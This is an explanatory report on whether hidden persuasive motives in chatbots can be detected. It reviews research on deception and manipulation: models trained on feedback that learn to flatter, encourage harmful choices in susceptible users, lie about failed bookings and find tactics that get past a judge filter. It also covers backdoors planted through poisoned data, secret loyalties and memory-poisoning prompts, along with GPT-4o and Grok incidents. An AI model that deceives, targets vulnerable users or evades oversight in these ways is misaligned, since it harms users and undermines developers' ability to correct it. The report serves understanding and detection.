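# Can developers detect or control hidden motives in chatbots that persuade users?

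## What is a hidden motive in a chatbot, and from whom is it hidden?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Companies use chatbots as shop assistants, tutors and general advisers, and the answers affect what people believe, buy and do. Users want most of that influence. A chatbot has a hidden motive if it consistently pushes toward an end that it does not disclose and that its developer, the company that trained the underlying model, either did not specify or does not know about. "Motive" here means a pattern in behaviour and does not imply inner experience.

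Suppose a woman asks the chatbot on a household-advice site whether to repair her seven-year-old washing machine for €140 or replace it. The reply is friendly and well organised. It explains that a second fault often follows the first in older machines and that newer ones use less water, and it suggests a brand that costs around €600. It covers the repair in half a sentence. Every statement in the reply is true, and she buys the new machine.

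The reply steers the reader toward one option, but the reader cannot tell why from the text. Replacement may really have been the better option, or the model may have learned about washing machines mostly from appliance sellers. The site's owner may have instructed it to promote the brand, or the brand's marketing department may have planted its name in a web page that the chatbot read before answering. The wording could be identical in all these cases. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, illustrates the general point with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. He argues that one has to know how the sentence came about to classify it.

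### Where a push can enter

A chatbot is built in layers controlled by different people. The developer first pretrains a model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Human writing includes sales patter and emotional blackmail, and language models seem to learn both persuasive and manipulative ways of writing from the internet, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Outsiders can also deliberately add text to the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites an experiment in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a fixed response to a specific trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

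The developer then fine-tunes the model on human ratings. People can score sample replies but not millions of them, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters, and adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well. This process can pass a systematic mistake in the reward model on to the chatbot. If the reward model scored replies that end in a definite purchase slightly too high, that would be enough to explain the washing-machine answer.

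The operator, the business that deploys the model in its own product, can also give it a hidden motive. The operator writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. One sentence in that prompt can be enough. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an airline assistant with a customer who says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal in the system prompt, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it strongly suggested the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

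The last layers are filled in during use. Many assistants remember facts and preferences between conversations, and many read web pages or documents before they answer. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes how companies exploit this memory. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a website opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies over 60 days of email traffic. These are attempts, and how well they worked varied by assistant and over time. Instructions hidden in a document or web page can have the same effect when the assistant processes it.

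The layers differ in who can inspect them. An operator can read its system prompt, and users of most assistants can read their saved memories in the settings. Pretraining and fine-tuning produce a very large set of numbers, which contains no readable instruction such as "recommend this brand".

### When a push amounts to a motive

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, provides a working definition. The team trained a model to have a secret aim and had other researchers search for it. Under their definition, a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that end across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. An ordinary chatbot, for example, has the objective of being helpful. An objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. The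 definition does not require the model to represent the objective internally or the developer to have trained for it, and a model can have several conflicting objectives.

The most important phrase is "across a wide variety of settings". In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) use a broader concept, "hidden intentions", which they sort into ten categories, from undisclosed product placement to excessive caution. To show that each category exists in real models, they looked for at least one clear instance per model. One instance shows that a behaviour occurs, but not whether it comes from a motive, an isolated error, a fixed bias or a habit.

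Asking the same question many times exposes errors, because errors don't consistently favour one answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore put each question to a model 20 times without giving it a goal, and kept the question only if at least 80% of the clear answers favoured the same option. If the answers later swung to the other option, chance was a poor explanation.

Repeating the same test can't distinguish a hidden motive from a fixed bias, because a chatbot that always favours the first option in a list, or the more expensive one, will also recommend the €600 machine every time. Testers can separate the two by changing the circumstances so that the bias and the suspected motive would lead to different recommendations, for instance by making the brand the cheaper option. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this idea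 to an agent that moves around a grid. The agent's behaviour stayed consistent when the researchers rearranged the grid without making the task harder, although irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it. The researchers also warn that an agent that fails to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, so a chatbot that promotes a brand clumsily may still have a motive to promote it.

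Distinguishing a motive from a set of habits is harder. Fine-tuning might teach a model many separate tricks that all happen to serve one end, and in situations like those it was trained on, nobody could tell these tricks from a motive. Marks and colleagues had to solve this problem for their own model, whose intended objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even where users would not want it. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented errors of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five. The model also began to exploit those five more, which it should not have done if it had learned only 47 separate habits.

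A second test moved further from the training. The researchers gave the model a few news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model preference, such as one for code blocks, and asked a question about a different article. The model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer. It did so more often than when the article attributed the preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers, so suggestibility alone can't explain the result. This difference was near zero before the fine-tuning and grew during it. I know of no cleaner way to tell an aim from a habit, but the test worked because the researchers had written the list of 52 errors themselves. An investigator of a commercial chatbot has no such list and must guess which unfamiliar case would reveal a hidden motive.

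The remaining piece of evidence is who benefits from the push. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open models of three sizes to encourage users toward extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. In test conversations that met the conditions for this behaviour, it appeared about 70% of the time. When the researchers replaced him with a different politician and changed nothing else, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations. Swapping only the beneficiary is a simple control that would also work for the washing-machine brand.

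It also found that one model, trained without counterexamples, responded for the wrong politician in 19% of conversations, mostly for politicians with a similar profile. Was its aim to help one man or his political camp? Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such questions have no objective answer. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path fits all three. In their view, a goal is only a description that fits the behaviour more or less well. This is a fair objection to searching for the one true motive, but it matters less to investigators, who can look for a case where two descriptions predict different replies. For example, "sell this brand" and "sell new machines" predict different replies when the brand is out of stock. The difference matters because only the first points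 to a particular beneficiary.

### Four origins

A chatbot can have a hidden motive that nobody chose. If someone did choose it, that person may be an operator, an outsider or a member of the developer's staff, and what each party knows about the motive depends on who chose it.

| Who chose the aim | What the developer knows | What the operator knows | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; it arose in training | Has the training data and scores, but has not recognised the aim | Only how the model behaves | Only the replies |
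| The operator | Usually not the particular instruction | Everything; it wrote the instruction | The replies, not the system prompt |
| An outsider | Nothing, until it finds the planted text | Nothing, unless it checks what the model reads | Nothing, though a planted memory may be visible in the settings |
| Someone inside the developer | That person knows; colleagues may not | Nothing | Nothing |

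The operator's aim affects what the customer reads only if the model follows the operator's instruction, and that depends on the developer. When Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models an overt sales goal, the Gemini models pursued it in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in 2.1% or less.

The people within a developer may not all know about a chatbot's hidden motive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes models that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Possible actors, which the paper calls principals, include a state, a corporation and an executive of an AI company. If the principal is an executive, the motive is hidden from most of the company, and the executive who knows about it has power over the people who would look for it.

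### Persuasion, manipulation and influence without an intender

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any influence on beliefs or choices. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the harmful part of it. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh, while manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They count manipulation as a harm even when no bad decision follows, and they measure it separately from its effects. In their experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

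The boundary of manipulation is contentious in practice, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, groups most definitions under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and finds counterexamples to each of the first two. Dressing up for a job interview influences people without giving them much of a reason, yet few would call it manipulative. Nagging is often manipulative but involves no trick. Defining manipulation as pressure covers nagging but misses deception. A workable definition for detection is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though it leaves some cases unclear.

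A chatbot can have a hidden motive without manipulating anyone. The washing-machine reply could steer its reader with true and relevant reasons that all favor one side, without the reader knowing what the reply is meant to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between covert influence and covert intent. A person may know that someone is advising her and still not know what the adviser wants.

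*Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leaves intention out of the definition. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked to the company's language model LaMDA in 2022 and came to believe that it was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him. The case shows that persuasion can happen by accident, but one man's change of mind is not evidence that LaMDA consistently pushed users toward a particular belief.

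A chatbot can consistently push users in one direction without anyone intending it, but some process of selection has to take the place of intention. Klenk gives the example of a shop owner who lets software try out several web designs and keep whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a trick that the owner never thought of. Training a chatbot on ratings can work in a similar way, since it strengthens whatever scored well. Definitions that require a deliberate manipulator, such as that of Akbulut and colleagues, fit these cases badly. Klenk proposes a better-fitting test, under which influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the aim of showing people reasons does not explain the means used. An "aim" here can be the function of a design, which requires no mind, but the test excludes pure accidents. Carroll and colleagues also separate incidental from systematic behaviour,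 and insist that designers stay responsible for both. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the moral question of how to judge influence with no identifiable human intention behind it, which remains open.

### Noticing, identifying, attributing

An investigator who starts from a suspicious reply has three separate tasks. To detect that the chatbot is steering the user, the investigator needs some idea of what it would have recommended otherwise. To identify the aim, the investigator needs to compare cases in which the beneficiary or the circumstances change. To trace the steering to its source, the investigator needs evidence such as a system prompt, a stored memory, a training file or a person's account.

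Jiang and colleagues make a related split for people who see only the conversation, but their middle task is to judge whether a reply pushes through ordinary salesmanship or by exploiting something the customer disclosed. Their human annotators agreed closely on whether a reply pushed an option (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69).

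Attributing a push to the operator is a separate problem, because models also push without instructions. With no goal in the system prompt, the nine open models in the study steered customers toward the option the models had not favoured when asked neutrally in 13.9% of replies. With an overt goal, they did so in 54.1%. If one assistant in ten had such a goal, 1,000 replies would include about 54 pushes from the 100 replies with a goal and 125 from the 900 without one. An investigator who blamed the operator for every push would then be wrong about seven times in ten.

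People can recognise which views a chatbot favours without knowing why it favours them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Anyone could see that Musk's opinion mattered. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its own origins, but a deliberate choice by someone inside the company could have looked the same to outsiders.

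## How can training give a chatbot a persuasive aim that nobody chose?

A developer cannot directly measure whether a conversation left a user better off, so it trains the chatbot on stand-ins it can measure, such as whether she pressed a thumbs-up button, bought something or came back the next day. People tend to like answers that help them, so helpful replies usually score well. But a manipulative reply can score higher than a helpful one, and training reinforces whichever scores higher.

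*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training at Meta, across 15 versions of the chatbot characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured in week-long comparisons between groups of users. These comparisons can't score a single reply, so the team trained reward models to estimate how engaging annotators would find a reply, and other models to predict reactions such as whether the user writes again within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on the measure of depth. Meta chose this goal, but the goal doesn't specify how a reply should get a person to keep writing, so training can teach the chatbot to push users in ways that nobody intended.

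### How a score becomes a push

In a typical round of training, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a bad habit more common. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for training on human ratings.) In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

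new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how far the developer lets the model move from its original behaviour to get higher scores. For a given message, a habit becomes more common if and only if replies with the habit have a higher average weight than replies without it, whatever the reason for their scores. Because the weights are exponential, a few rare replies with very high scores can make a habit more common under strong pressure, even if the habit scores worse on average. If the original model almost never shows the habit, there is little to amplify. Picking the best-scoring of several replies, without further training, has a similar effect.

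Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If annotators prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree. OpenAI said its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was flattering because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which fits this account.

The formula also shows how a small minority of users can shape a chatbot. Suppose that 1,000 people each tell a chatbot that they are tempted to gamble with their savings. For 980 of them, a discouraging reply has a 70% chance of a thumbs-up and an encouraging reply has a 30% chance. The other 20 want permission. They approve of discouragement 40% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The original model encourages 1% of people in either group, and something in the conversation, such as a remark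 about trusting the chatbot completely, tells the groups apart. With the chance of a thumbs-up as the score, training has these effects:

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share of the 20 who get encouragement | Share of the 980 who get encouragement | Encouraging replies in total | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1% | 1% | 10 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 69.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.02% | 12.2 | 70.0% |
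| 20 | 99.6% | under 0.001% | 19.9 | 70.4% |

At a pressure of 5, the total number of encouraging replies falls by about two thirds, but the 20 people who want permission are eleven times as likely to get it. Approval rises at every step. A developer who tracked only the totals and the approval rate would think at this point that the chatbot had become safer and more popular.

### The experiment with susceptible users

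*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues; 2024 preprint, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) reports this pattern in an experiment with simulated users. The models are now dated, but the experiment's design makes the mechanism easy to follow.

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version. They built four settings with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

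| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot talks to someone tempted by drink, drugs, gambling or theft | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| An assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, table or event, and the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it |
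| A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Later replies, if the user had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in the third setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme.

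In these runs every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value an uncomfortable truth. So the researchers divided the therapy users into a majority who gave good ratings to sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. The chatbot also received notes about each user, as an assistant with a memory would, and the notes on the minority described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. The chatbot told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, and helped him look for alternatives when they described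 him as open to other ways of managing stress.

The model could learn to target susceptible users even without the word "gullible" in the notes. The researchers tested this with populations split evenly between susceptible users and others. When the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target the group described as gullible. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful. When the opening messages and notes were identical, so that the model could tell users apart only by their responses during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with others. An investigator therefore cannot find the targeted group just by looking for words that suggest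 weakness, since any trait that correlates with generous ratings can serve as the cue.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. The team ran two published tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and scores often barely changed even for models trained on susceptible users alone. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. The tests contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour. Language models acting as judges did better when they read conversations from the training situations, at least where the harm was blatant, but only the developer has those conversations.

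### What happened when the researchers tried to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved scores on the published tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often helped, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking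 whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. GPT-4o-mini could see that the bookings had failed and had been told explicitly that hiding an error from the user counts as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised harm well, and the conversations it passed were much milder than the model's average output. But the model still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases. A filter that checks each conversation separately may therefore fail to prevent a harmful tendency, because many small effects in the same direction can add up during training.

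### Training for sales, votes and belief

Developers can also train chatbots on signals other than thumbs-up ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, they made false or harmful statements more often after training in nine of ten comparisons. One of them advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

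The percentages in the summary make the effect sound larger than it was. The reported 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by up to 57%, from about nine pitches to fifteen, and the model that wrote them won hardly any more customers than before. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell as engagement rose. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by biography. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased again, but the average change in election disinformation was zero and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competition for an audience can make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the audience and the model.

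A newer study found a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, that the accused was guilty. Training rewarded it for how far it moved the juror's belief, plus a little for correct formatting. When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, the smaller Qwen model raised that estimate by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Because the list of evidence is fixed, a judge can check each claim against it, which is much harder in an open debate or an advertisement.

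Wei and colleagues also found that misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror to change his mind were among the tactics associated with the largest shifts in belief, but so was logical argument. The reward therefore did not require dishonesty, but it was the same whether the chatbot persuaded honestly or dishonestly, and training moved toward whatever tactics worked and were easy to find.

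*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result in bargaining. Buyer and seller agents trained to maximise their own gain became more deceptive, even though the researchers had not rewarded deception and had included a training term that kept each model close to its original behaviour.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

Training gave the models in these experiments a reason to influence someone in the very situation being tested. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether a chatbot would start persuading people in ordinary conversation, using 600 claims that ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. A simulated user began by doubting a claim, the chatbot received no instruction to persuade, and a judge model assessed whether its first reply tried to win the user over to the claim. The test measures attempts to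 persuade, not whether anyone changes their mind.

The researchers first tried steering Qwen2.5-7B, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used patterns for being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and another taken from examples of persuasion. None of these reliably increased the model's attempts to persuade, but fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, did. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 factual arguments on harmless topics, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%, and for plainly harmful claims in 4%, up from 0%. A different model, fine-tuned on examples of evil behaviour, argued for conspiracy theories in 70% of cases and for plainly harmful claims in 82%, and it nearly stopped arguing for harmless facts.

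The harmless data is the worrying case for developers, because a company might well train a shopping assistant on good sales arguments. But each harmless training example in the study paired a claim with an argument, so the model may just have learned to answer claims by arguing. The fine-tuned model often took a firm stand for or against a claim where the original had weighed both sides. A chatbot can become more opinionated in this way without having any particular aim. Chang and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model with one set of persuasive texts, and no human checked the judge's decisions.

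### Traits inherited from another model

A developer can also pass on a tendency without rewarding it, by training a chatbot on text that another model wrote. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 demonstration by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically named the cat, though the fine-tuning data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with a small Qwen model.

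Later experiments make it unlikely that a stray word carried the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the researchers removed every visible reference to the trait from the teacher's output before training the student. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the internal weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They take this as a sign that the trait travels through structure the two models share, not through meaning. If so, reading the training data would not reveal it. The trait may also change in transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), when the teacher had a favourite among 30 colours, the student often became more likely to name that colour or a related one.

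An AI judge can also pass on a trait through its scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers and one judge's scores for them still took on some of the judge's dispositions, including undesirable ones. This matters because many developers now use AI judges in place of human raters. But the researchers detected no transfer when they built judges with the same preference from other data or on another model.

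The effect may be narrower than these results suggest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether LoRA explains the results with GPT-4o. A judge with a slight preference for one brand might also pass it on to a shopping assistant in the same way, but that is an inference from experiments on much simpler traits, such as a favourite animal.

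### Do simulated users and small models exaggerate the effect?

Most of this evidence comes from language models playing people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed and risky choices that led to good experiences. They wanted to show that targeting can emerge, and they did not estimate how often it does.

The best comparison with real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. They combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million messages each. The version that weighted hearts most received 28% more of them (up from about 0.10% to 0.128% of replies), but its helpfulness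 score fell by 16%. It became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and said "bye" in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.7%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model had learned to end conversations, sometimes right after a greeting.

This is far milder than encouraging a relapse, and it suggests that the simulations exaggerate how quickly and how badly a chatbot goes wrong when other rewards restrain it. It is weaker evidence that targeting does not happen. Han and colleagues looked for changes by reading examples and measuring how positive the tone was, and they say this could miss subtler ones. Special treatment of 2% of users would hardly have shown up with either method. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are perhaps most likely to be dependent.

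Two other results suggest that models trained this way also sway real people. El and Zou asked people to choose between product descriptions from the original Llama model and the trained version, and they chose the trained version's 520 times out of 925 (56%). This confirms the gain in appeal, but not the harm. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people of wrong answers.

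The objection that the models were small is less convincing. Williams and colleagues saw the same kind of harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test in which a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers. Still, none of this shows what a current commercial chatbot would learn from the thumbs-up ratings of a few susceptible users.

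### An aim or a tactic?

Marks and colleagues count a push as an objective only if it carries over to settings absent from training. The "bye" habit fails this test because it was tied to one surface feature of popular replies. The other results come closer to meeting it. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour carried over easily to new topics within a setting, and in some cases to other settings. The model that had learned to recommend risky choices also lied consistently about bookings, which it had not been trained on. The models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors invented more facts when selling houses or giving nutrition advice.

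The models mostly carried over a way of influencing people, such as telling them what they want to hear or making up support for a claim. A model with an aim would also have to change its methods when the old ones stopped serving that aim. Investigators could adapt the news-article test of Marks and colleagues by telling the chatbot that its users now reward blunt honesty. A chatbot that kept flattering them would be acting from habit, while one that became blunt might be seeking their approval.

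The models' written reasoning does not establish what their motives were. When Williams and colleagues asked the therapy model to explain its motives before replying, it usually wrote that encouraging drug use was for the user's own good. In a few cases it wrote that it wanted to keep the user dependent. But the researchers had pressed it hard to find a deeper motive, and the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its reply.

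On this evidence, training on a stand-in can give small models manipulative tactics that generalise, but it has not clearly given them an aim of their own. The flexible pursuit of approval is easier to see in the training process than in the model. When the filter in the booking setting blocked false claims of success, the next rounds of training produced tactics that got past it, though the model may never have represented approval as a goal. This makes little difference to users, because the push is just as consistent. If developers remove one tactic but keep training on the same score, they are likely to get another.

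## Which deployed chatbots have pushed users in ways their makers did not intend?

In April 2025 OpenAI began using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. This was close to repeating the experiment with simulated users on real ones. OpenAI later published two accounts of what went wrong, so this is one of the best documented cases of a chatbot learning to push users in a way its developer did not want.

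### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote. One of them jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT praised the plan's potential. Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

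OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to short-term feedback. Its second account said the update combined several changes, including the new rating signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

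OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The results of its automated tests of the model's behaviour were generally good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of customers, who liked it. This trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it counted, among other things, the thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to earn.

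OpenAI says some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the problem and released the model anyway. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than the testers' judgement, and it has since called the launch the wrong decision.

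The first repair took about three days. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours more. But the restored version, which had first been released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this on X when he complained about the last couple of updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an older version because it wanted to keep the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

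The milder push therefore lasted much longer than the blatant one. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused a crisis, because some of the people might have become ill anyway.

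In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional beliefs more often. OpenAI had also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' concerns block a launch. But the commercial pressure remained, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

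### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering ordinary questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and also got a reply about "white genocide". She told Newsday (2025) that the answers made nearly identical points whatever the question, which convinced her that someone had written the response into the system and made it appear far more often than intended.

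xAI confirmed most of this late the following day. Someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a specific response on a political topic, without authorisation and in breach of company policy. By then the replies had stopped and someone had deleted many of them. The public noticed the push within hours but waited almost two days for an explanation, and xAI's statement did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspected Elon Musk, the company's owner, but conceded that it had no proof.

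xAI had already blamed a member of staff in February, when users found instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. After the May incident it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor the replies around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a software update at around 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored some discarded instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These told Grok to be unafraid of giving offence, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Grok therefore added hate speech to threads that already contained it. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled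 the bot. The company then removed the old code and rebuilt that part of the system.

xAI found the cause by running Grok with different parts of its instructions removed and seeing which ones mattered. This works well when the push comes from a few lines of readable text. OpenAI could not remove a line from GPT-4o in the same way, because its training had altered the model itself.

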